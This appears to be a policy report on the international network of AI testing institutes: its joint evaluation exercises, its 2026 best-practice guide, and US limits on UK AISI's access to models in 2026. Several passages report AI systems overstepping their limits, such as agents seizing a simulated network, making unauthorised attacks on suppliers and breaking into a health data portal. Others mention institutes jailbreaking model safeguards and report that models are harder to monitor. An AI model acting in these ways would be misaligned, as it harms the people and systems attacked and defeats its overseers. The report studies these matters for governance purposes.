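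Model E's success rate on Intercode was about 68% and Model F's was about 57%. If every failed attempt with signs of such a fault would otherwise have succeeded, Model E would have reached about 72% and Model F about 74%, reversing their order. The true effect was almost certainly smaller, because an error message does not show that the error caused the failure, and a better agent could have worked around many of the faults. Still, an 11-point lead is not reliable evidence that one model is better at hacking until somebody has checked the test for faults.

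### What several governments could add

Native speakers caught problems that would have been missed if the prompts and answers had only been translated. Canada's graders assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem rude, so graders had to recognise more indirect ones. Kenya's new tasks covered risks from its own region.

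A single rich institute could buy some of this by hiring translators and lawyers. As Adan and colleagues point out, the Network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member. Independent teams are harder to replace. Singapore's faulty settings in the pilot were discovered because its score differed from those of the American and British teams. If Singapore had run the same test three times alone, it would probably have got about 90% each time.

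The later exercises made less use of this advantage. Singapore ran the main tests for every language in the second exercise and in the fraud part of the third. Japan and Australia each repeated the second exercise's tests in one language. In the third, France tried a different prompt for the judge models, and Korea varied the temperature and model size. Using one platform saved time, but it also meant the tests missed the same things in every language.

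These exercises also take a lot of people. The report on the third exercise credits 70 contributors from nine institutes, many of whom presumably worked part-time. Four came from Kenya and three from Japan, so a small institute can contribute usefully without a large testing team.

### Joint tests of unreleased models

The stated purpose of all three exercises was to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a particular model was safe. The institutes named the two models in the second exercise but not which score belonged to which, and they did not name the models in the third at all. Anonymity may have made it easier for the institutes to take part, but it also prevented the public from pressing a particular developer to fix the problems the institutes found.

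American involvement declined over the three exercises. The US center helped lead the first and commented on the hacking results in the second, but the United States is not listed as a participant in the third. The third exercise still used a version of Cybench that the center had adapted and published, so foreign institutes can evidently keep using shared software after the country that published it stops taking part.

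Late in 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes tested two named American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave each developer their findings before it released the model. In the Claude test, each institute ran "separate but complementary tests", according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes this as parallel testing, which is more accurate than "joint". The o1 test worked in much the same way. American intelligence and cybersecurity officials helped with its hacking tests, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

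Both institutes found that they could get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases or routinely. The agreement is convincing because they used different collections of jailbreaks. Their hacking results did not agree so well:

| New model | US test: new model | US test: best older model | UK test: new model | UK test: best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
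| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The American figures cover 40 public challenges, and the British ones cover only apprentice-level tasks from a partly private set of 47. In the American tests, Claude did slightly worse than the best model already available and o1 did better. In the British tests, Claude did better and o1 did worse. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially on the British side, where the o1 test had 13 apprentice-level tasks and one more success would have added about eight percentage points. But a government that saw only one institute's results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model deserved more attention.

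The two institutes may also have been measuring different skills. Every challenge that only o1 solved in the American test involved cryptography. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) count a task towards the 45% if any of ten attempts succeeded. On single attempts, o1 succeeded 34.5% of the time. With the same chance on every task, it would have solved about 98% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved only 45%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and the rest almost never. That difference between tasks is more useful than either average to someone worried about a particular kind of attack.

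The institutes had only brief access to the models, the early version of o1 had trouble using tools, and Britain did not publish its biology findings. The institutes said that their results did not show whether either model was safe to release.

Adan and colleagues could find no fourth exercise published by the Network by October 2026. It is unclear whether the American and British institutes have published another joint test of an unreleased model since o1. The two institutes' 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards is known mainly from the companies' accounts.

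## Whether the international network has shaped standards

Besides running joint exercises, the Network has published two voluntary texts on how to test AI models: a list of principles in February 2026 and a guide for outside testers in July 2026. By early December 2026, there was little public evidence that either had changed how anyone outside the member institutes tests models.

### From Seoul to San Diego

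The Network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, they intended to share resources and data, improve research methods and develop international standards. The UK government said in a press release that the countries would "align their work on research, standards and testing". The leaders were more cautious in the summit's main declaration, promising only to "strive" to share best practices. The statement of intent was not legally binding, so each government could decide how much to do.

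The signatories and the Network's ten members differ slightly. Germany and Italy signed but are not members, while Kenya is a member but did not sign.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" and "institutes" from the Network's name. Britain became Network Coordinator. The members committed to "re-double their shared focus" on the science of measuring AI, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. This aim is narrower than the one announced in Seoul, which included developing international standards. It was probably easier for the Trump administration to support, and the US center hosted the meeting.

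### The February 2026 principles

The San Diego discussions led to eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out on 12 February 2026. Testers should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before building or running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the goal, whether that is the model's best performance or its everyday performance;
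- check for faults, for example by reading records of what the model did;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that non-specialists can understand;
- estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few careful testers would object to any of this, and most of it is too general for an outsider to judge whether an institute has complied. For example, nobody can say how much thought about other cultures is enough. Uncertainty estimates are an exception, because anyone can check whether a report includes them.

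Members left five questions open. They had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would occur, what testers should do first when money is short, or what testers should keep secret. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and did not know how best to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it.

### What the July 2026 guide asks of testers

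The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first full guide, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul, and UK AISI announced it on 23 July 2026. The guide advises third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated tests, in which software or a judge model grades the answers, and assumes the tester is using an existing test. The institutes do not promise to follow the advice themselves.

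#### Comparability

The guide separates grading a model's answers from the settings used to produce them. Grading should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. The settings may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. Testers should keep the prompt the same if they want to know how two models respond to it, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the best each can do.

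This advice would have solved only some of the problems in the Network's 2024 pilot. A common grading method would have removed part of the gap on the mathematics test, but not the gap of more than nine points on the reading test, which came mainly from differences in the teams' prompts. The guide allows such differences as long as testers document them, so two institutes could follow it and still publish scores that far apart, though the documentation should make the gap easier to explain.

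#### Elicitation

The most specific advice concerns elicitation. Members warn testers against adjusting prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, which they call one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For example, suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate with each prompt is 50%. If the scores vary independently, the best prompt will score about 59% through luck alone.

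To prevent this, the guide recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for informal exploration;
- 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which testers should not look at until they have finished adjusting.

The percentages are a rule of thumb that works badly for small tests. A set of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. With 12 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. The members acknowledge that the number of questions matters more than the percentage and advise testers to calculate how many they need.

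Other advice addresses faults that the joint exercises exposed. Testers should compare a judge model's grades with human grades on a representative sample, keep full records of each run, and read those of failed attempts. They should also note the model's settings, which company hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on. If the model's output includes a remark that it might be in a test, they should report this alongside the score.

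All this takes staff and computing power. The members do not say which steps a tester with a small budget should prioritize, although such testers are a large part of the intended audience.

#### What the guide leaves out

The guide excludes most of the tests that have produced the strongest evidence about frontier risks. Most of the findings below appeared earlier, but the one about tendencies comes from a September 2026 entry in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

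| Kind of test left out | A government finding from such a test | Guidance recommended instead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 runs | The US draft NIST AI 800-2, a protocol from the private evaluator METR, and two research papers |
| Safeguard tests | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 | None |
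| Tests of tendencies | In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models | None |
| Human uplift studies | People with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus | A paper from the think tank RAND |

The guide also does not explain how to interpret results. Two institutes could agree that a model answers 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and still disagree about whether the public is in danger. Governments need help with that judgement when they decide whether to act.

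The members sensibly chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first, and they note that much of the advice also applies to agents. But the Network had published a joint exercise on agents a year earlier, and in February 2025 UK AISI had issued its own principles for testing safeguards, which it hoped would encourage developers to test them in a standard way. The members therefore had material on some of the harder subjects but did not turn it into common advice. They plan to address agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

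More surprisingly, the guide has no specific advice on testing in more than one language, although languages were the main subject of the second joint exercise and appear among the February principles.

### Where the text came from

The guide does not name its authors, but its bibliography shows which members supplied material. Of the 27 works listed, at least five come from UK AISI, three from NIST or the US center, and one from the British and American institutes together. Two come from Singapore's technology regulator and one from the European Commission. Most of the rest are academic papers and work by private evaluators. The institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Korea issued none of the 27.

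The guide draws most on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on automated tests that NIST released for public comment early in 2026. It refers readers to the draft about ten times and takes from it the three aims for designing a test: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. The advice on dividing questions into three sets comes from UK AISI. Singapore contributed a handbook on testing applications, and the guide recommends both Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, and Britain's Inspect. It cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on the need to show that results are valid and reproducible.

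The US center had already claimed some of the credit in February, when it said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the agreed principles reflected many of its own efforts, including the draft.

This pattern supports the argument that institutes need technical work of their own to influence common methods, but it does not show that they need early access to unreleased models. UK AISI's advice on elicitation probably draws heavily on its tests of frontier models, whereas Singapore's handbook covers everyday applications and the EU contributed a regulatory code. Britain was also the coordinator, so it may have cited its own work partly because its staff knew that work best.

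The guide's bibliography does not list the joint exercises. Participants may have brought lessons from the exercises to the guide, but the members did not use the published results as evidence. If the exercises were meant to prepare for common standards, the connection should be clearer.

#### Contributions from smaller members

France, Canada, Singapore and the EU's AI Office published their own papers alongside the guide, each addressing a question that the members had left open in February. These papers are the best evidence that members other than Britain and the United States also contribute.

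The French institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. It then advises them to start with light testing and go deeper only if they find something. This advice is more practical for a small institute than what the guide offers on the same question.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by the Canadian institute published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), argues for openness by default and asks testers to declare conflicts of interest. It also shows why uncertainty matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may not mean that it is better. For sensitive findings, the paper proposes different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. It suggests that testers could share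 jailbreak methods securely with members of the Network. This would allow more sharing than Thurnherr's proposal, which would withhold pre-release test results from the full group.

Singapore's paper is about testing complete products. These papers show that an institute can help answer a difficult question without testing unreleased models. However, each institute published its paper under its own name, and the Network has not adopted the papers as common text.

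Singapore, a different kind of counterexample, hosted scientists from China and the West in May 2026 to discuss AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that included researchers from Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They took part as individuals, so their agreement commits no government. Even so, a country with no leading frontier developer convened people outside the reach of the Network, which has no Chinese member.

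### Who uses the Network's work

The Canadian paper cites the July guide, but Canada is a member of the group that wrote it. The guide would be in use if a tester changed a procedure because of it, an auditor applied it to a client, or a regulator required it. There seem to be no clear public examples of this so far.

British software has spread much further, as the wide use of Inspect shows. But the Network cannot take credit for Inspect, because UK AISI released it in April 2024, a month before the Seoul statement. In June 2026 UK AISI also published an engineering playbook describing how it runs evaluations, hoping to make it easier for others to start testing.

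Auditors are the most likely early users of the guide, since they are third-party evaluators and the companies in the White House Accord must hire auditors by the end of 2026. But those auditors will mainly check whether a company's internal controls work, and the guide covers little of that. Companies also choose their own auditors, so nobody can require them to use the Network's methods.

A regulator could adopt the Network's common evaluation methods as standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Australian government's plans for binding AI standards, announced on 10 November 2026. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and Australia's institute would give technical advice to a new regulator. The institute belongs to the Network and agreed in May to work with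 UK AISI on best practice in evaluation, so it would have good reason to recommend the common methods. The government has not yet published a draft law or said which methods it will accept.

In the EU, standards have so far influenced the network, rather than the reverse. The code of practice appeared in July 2025, a year before the guide that cites it.

Formal standard-setting in the United States does not depend on the Network either. NIST's consortium of companies and researchers writes "zero drafts", early texts that it submits to private-sector standards bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. One of the consortium's groups is drafting a text on testing. Other Network members may influence these drafts by commenting, but a country that wants a say in the eventual standard may have more influence in the standards body than in the Network.

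Five months is a short time to judge a technical guide, and formal standards usually take years. The guide also took fairly little effort to produce, since much of it adapts existing work. But the prediction that agreed methods would spread beyond the people who wrote them is still unconfirmed.

### Other routes to common norms

The UK AI Security Institute has started working directly on developers' conduct. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that existing practices have fallen behind because risks now arise while companies are still developing a model. Drawing on three years of testing, the institute sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. It wants to agree on best practice with developers and others rather than impose requirements, and some of that practice could later inform formal standards.

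These proposals are more relevant to the accidents of 2026 than the July guide is, because they concern how a company builds and controls a model. They also show how testing can lead to standards without the Network, when one institute uses its experience to persuade the few companies that matter most. But a developer can decline to take part, and other governments had no equal say in writing the proposals.

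That month, the US center and two American security agencies issued similar advice, consisting of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting, and draw partly on the center's experience of testing frontier models. British and American officials were therefore writing separate advice on closely related problems, although UK AISI also drew on its work with the US center.

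#### Wider forums

Larger bodies have found it easier to agree on evidence than on rules. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired. The report does not endorse any policy. It can give governments a common account of the risks, but it doesn't specify how developers should test their models.

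All 193 United Nations member states established a Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposed connecting the panel with the institutes in the Network, so that more countries could help decide what to measure and how. This would combine the panel's broad membership, which the Network lacks, with the institutes' experience of running tests. Agreement would probably take longer with so many more governments involved.

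Japan leads a separate AI safety project in the G7. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the various efforts a "cacophony". She thinks UK AISI is well placed to give independent assessments because the US and the EU both respect it. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told her that no single outside evaluator was likely to set global standards.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a way to communicate about incidents. Unlike the Network, the dialogue includes both leading AI powers, and it might matter more in an emergency than any testing guide. But it has not produced a public testing standard, and other countries are not part of it.

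Some scientists want a much stronger body. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international organisation to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, arguing that voluntary industry commitments were not enough (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). By contrast, the Dumfries House Principles, which industry leaders and others developed after a meeting convened by King Charles, do not prescribe any system of regulation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

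### American interests and global principles

The two governments that supplied most of the Network's text want different things from it. In its February statement, the US center said it aimed to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would continue to advocate for American interests. It also promised to support high-quality measurement science, and nothing in the July guide obviously favours American companies. But using an American draft as the main reference gives the United States an advantage, because its companies and testers already know the approach and others must adapt.

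In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said Britain would work with other "middle powers" on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview had made many countries interested in learning from it. Her account supports the view that testing attracts partners, though as a minister she had an incentive to praise her own institute.

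At the United Nations in September, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and promised to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) also reports that the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China endorsed.

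The Network has avoided this dispute by limiting its work to measurement. British and American officials will find it harder to agree on when a developer should delay a release or give outsiders access, and Burnham's global standards would have to settle both questions.

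## What happened when US officials restricted foreign testers' access in 2026

Between June and September 2026, US officials twice limited foreigners' access to new American models. UK AISI lost some of its access, although its staff were as skilled as before. This rough natural experiment suggests that access does not depend mainly on the quality of an institute's work.

### Executive Order 14409

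President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a way for the US government to examine the strongest models before almost anyone else. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring how well AI models can hack.
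2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

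Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The government originally wanted a 90-day period but reportedly shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order does not mention foreign testing institutes, so it is unclear whether UK AISI could be a trusted partner, or whether lending it a model for testing would count as a release. Suppose a developer has a model ready 35 days before its first partners receive it. UK AISI would have five weeks to test it if it could start immediately, but only five days if it had to wait for a full 30-day American review.

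The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The government has also not published a definition of a covered model or criteria for trusted partners. The article recommends that federally funded research centres assess the standard and that NIST publish the criteria. This would help allies as well as American companies, since a foreign institute currently cannot know what it must do to qualify.

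### The June suspension

Ten days after the order, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department imposed the ban through legally binding export controls rather than the voluntary order, and that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

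UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On 9 June, the day of the launch, the head of UK AISI's red team, Xander Davies, announced that his colleagues had developed a jailbreak within a few hours that produced harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes also allowed harmful multi-step tasks. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

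Some people at first suspected that this announcement had caused the ban, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Wall Street Journal instead attributed the ban to the report by Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic later gave the same explanation. If the suspicion had been correct, an institute would have lost access to a model, along with everyone else, because it published a weakness in it. Other testers might then have kept quiet about what they found.

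The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government under Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent a weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but the ban took that access away within days. Chatham House argued that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakened the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

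On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic was still talking to officials about when international partners could use Mythos 5 again. No ally is known to have negotiated an exemption. The controls ended after Anthropic held talks with the US government and trained a new filter for Fable 5.

UK AISI was soon testing Anthropic's models again. In July, Anthropic included the institute's hacking tests in its safety document for another model, Claude Opus 5. Late that month, UK AISI was also running Mythos 5 with Anthropic's filters switched off, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute again had much deeper access than an ordinary customer.

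### One model withheld and another shared

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to "a set of U.S. organizations", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

Foreign testers could still do some testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use with stronger safeguards. UK AISI could therefore attack Fable 5.1's safeguards after its release, as any customer could. But it could not properly measure what the model would do without them, and Mythos 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor. In Anthropic's test on an old version of the Firefox browser,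 it produced a full working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

Private organisations tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1 before its release. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI might have found more, given how quickly it had made progress against Fable 5, but the two models' safeguards were not identical.

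The exclusion worried British officials. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times article, quotes a government source who feared that UK AISI might stop getting the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request but had no confirmation. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

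Later in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, partly explained the exclusion when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs Parliament's business and trade committee. Byrne had complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that the committee's July request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In his letter, which ITPro quotes, de Zoete wrote that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US" had access to Mythos 5.1.

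Anthropic therefore seems to have excluded UK AISI because it is foreign rather than because its work was poor. Anthropic's treatment of the EU fits this explanation. On 10 September it gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro linked the request to those models, but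 other accounts refer only to new models in general.

CNA reported that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, so a government has good reason to want its own defenders to use it first. The danger was also in the news, because Australian officials had disclosed the day before Politico's report that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June.

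This is a better argument for delaying a wide release than for keeping a model from an allied government's testers. UK AISI would use the model to look for dangers, and it could report its findings to American as well as British officials. But every additional organisation that holds a powerful model with its safeguards off creates some risk, as UK AISI's own accident in July showed. US officials did not publicly give that accident as a reason for restricting access.

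A senior official gave Politico a simpler justification, saying the White House wanted to go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless American testers had already finished with the model. The policy may also have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

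The request closely resembles the process in Executive Order 14409, which gives the US government access to a model before partners. But the order creates a voluntary framework and does not direct companies to keep models from allies. OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have refused, though Anthropic had an obvious reason to cooperate after the June suspension.

Britain's public reply was mild. A government spokesperson said that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and American companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Officials played down the effect on the institute. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week presenting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety. Criticising Trump publicly could also have made the institute's access harder to recover.

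### How access returned

On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In his speech, quoted in The Tribune, he said that Britain had worked with the US government and AI companies for several weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks took place at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the king hosted AI developers, and at the United Nations in New York.

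Narayan's announcement did not establish that OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies named in the reported White House request, were sharing unreleased models with Britain again. The only model he named was Google's Argon. Google had also already given Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts on 30 September, with voluntary early access for the US government, according to Arab News. UK AISI was therefore testing Argon before its general release, but after people outside Google had used it.

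On 2 December, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before release. The models included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic had therefore given the institute deep access to Mythos 5.2 after excluding it from testing Mythos 5.1. The institute's Zero Energy tests had likewise used a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards.

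The length of the interruption is unclear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between Bloomberg's confirmation on 25 September and Narayan's speech, so it may measure the gap between two announcements rather than the time UK AISI had no access. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 41 days. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan spoke of retaining access rather than regaining it.

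### What explains the changes in access

The record differs from model to model:

| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI's known access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Tested the safeguards before release |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Ran hacking tests that Anthropic included in its safety document |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations only | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested before release |
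| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to vetted experts | Testing under way by 12 October |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | After Mythos 5.1 | Tested before release with safeguards off |

UK AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 but later tested Mythos 5.2. Its skill cannot explain the difference, because its testing ability did not drop at the end of August and recover by the autumn. The natural experiment is imperfect, though, because some hacking tests had also been paused over the summer. UK AISI had paused its riskiest ones after the July incident, and Anthropic's own pause on outside hacking tests had ended only on 31 August, the day before it released Mythos 5.1.

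These pauses could have contributed to the exclusion, but they do not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation, why OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, or why the White House later asked both companies to wait for an American review. Nationality explains the pattern better, although Anthropic has not said publicly why it left UK AISI out.

#### The home government's power

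The episode is strong evidence that a developer's home government can decide who tests a model first. In June the US government did this with a legal order, and in September it apparently needed only a request. UK AISI's reputation did not prevent either restriction. An institute that tests mainly foreign models therefore depends on a foreign government for access.

Foreign testers need good relations with the US government to test American models, but good relations do not guarantee access. Britain, one of America's closest allies, failed to get an exemption in June. Narayan said in October that British access depended on a long-standing relationship with the United States "built on trust".

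This counts against the prediction that access depends on the quality of an institute's technical work. Technical skill still seems to make American companies willing to share a model, since they would have had little reason to volunteer such deep access to an institute that found nothing. But diplomacy affects whether their government lets them share it.

#### Did UK AISI's skill help restore its access?

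Those who want institutes to put testing first can interpret the episode more favourably. UK AISI recovered its access quickly, perhaps because American companies and officials valued its work. Companies had a practical reason to want UK AISI testing their models again, since a developer would much rather learn of weaknesses like those it found in GPT-5.6 before criminals do. AI companies also took part in the talks that Narayan described. On the day of his speech, the BBC published an interview in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines.

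This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Narayan credited conversations with the US government and the companies, but did not say any particular test had persuaded them. As the minister responsible, he also had an incentive to present the outcome as a success for British diplomacy.

A third explanation is that the American testers may have finished their review, leaving the companies free to share the models regardless of British skill or diplomacy. The White House had asked the companies to wait for that review, and Executive Order 14409 provides for reviews of up to 30 days. Narayan spoke 18 days after Politico's report. If this explanation is right, UK AISI was never banned but had to wait for the Americans to finish, and it may have to wait again for the next model.

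How the US government treated other countries could help distinguish between these explanations. If it let a much weaker institute in another allied country test the same models at the same time, UK AISI's skill probably made little difference. If Britain got access before other close allies, the case that UK AISI's technical value mattered would be stronger. Neither government has published enough information to make this comparison.

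### What the two governments have not disclosed

The British and American governments have not published the terms on which UK AISI resumed testing, so it is not publicly known whether they made a written agreement, which companies it covers, or whether the United States must finish its own review before Britain begins. The order of the reviews matters most to the institute, because a guaranteed test may be of little use if it starts two days before the model's release.

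UK AISI may also have accepted limits on what it can publish or pass on. According to 凤凰网科技, the December report refers to the newest model the institute had tested by the codename DERWENT and does not disclose who developed it. An ordinary request for commercial confidentiality could explain this, so it is not evidence that the US government imposed a secret condition. But such a condition would matter for international coordination. If Britain had to promise not to share its findings with Canada or Japan in order to keep its testing programme, countries that rely on British testing would lose access to the results.

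Those countries are exposed even without such a condition. If Canada had left all hacking tests to UK AISI, in September it would have had no British pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1 and little chance of getting the model for its own staff to test. Dividing the work among several institutes does not protect them if they all depend on models from one country whose government can stop foreign testing.

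The United States could reduce the damage by sharing its test results. If the US center had tested Mythos 5.1 and given UK AISI its detailed findings, Britain would still have had the information, though it would have lost the chance to check it. American officials could protect their head start this way and still warn an ally about a serious danger. Whether they did so in September is not public.

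## How institutes with different mandates compare

UK AISI, the US center and the EU's AI Office do similar technical work under very different conditions. UK AISI is well funded but has no power over developers, most of which are foreign. The US center is part of a standards agency in the country where most leading developers are based. The EU AI Office has legal powers the other two lack, but few if any frontier developers are European. The other seven members of the Network have smaller or newer bodies.

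### Money, staff and access

| | UK AISI | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access to models, and impose fines (since August 2026) |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, plus an additional £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus half of a two-year $10 million loan | €46.5 million in set-up funding (2024) |
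| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's total (mid-2026) | Over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (mid-2026) |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and restricted for a time in September 2026 | Voluntary, under agreements with five developers (May 2026) | None to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, before its powers took effect |
| Tests | More than 30 models by December 2025, with many results published | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, with publication restricted since June | Took part in the Network's 2025 hacking tests |
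| Role in the Network | Coordinator since December 2025 | Hosted the December 2025 meeting and supplied the main draft behind the 2026 guide | Published a paper alongside the 2026 guide |

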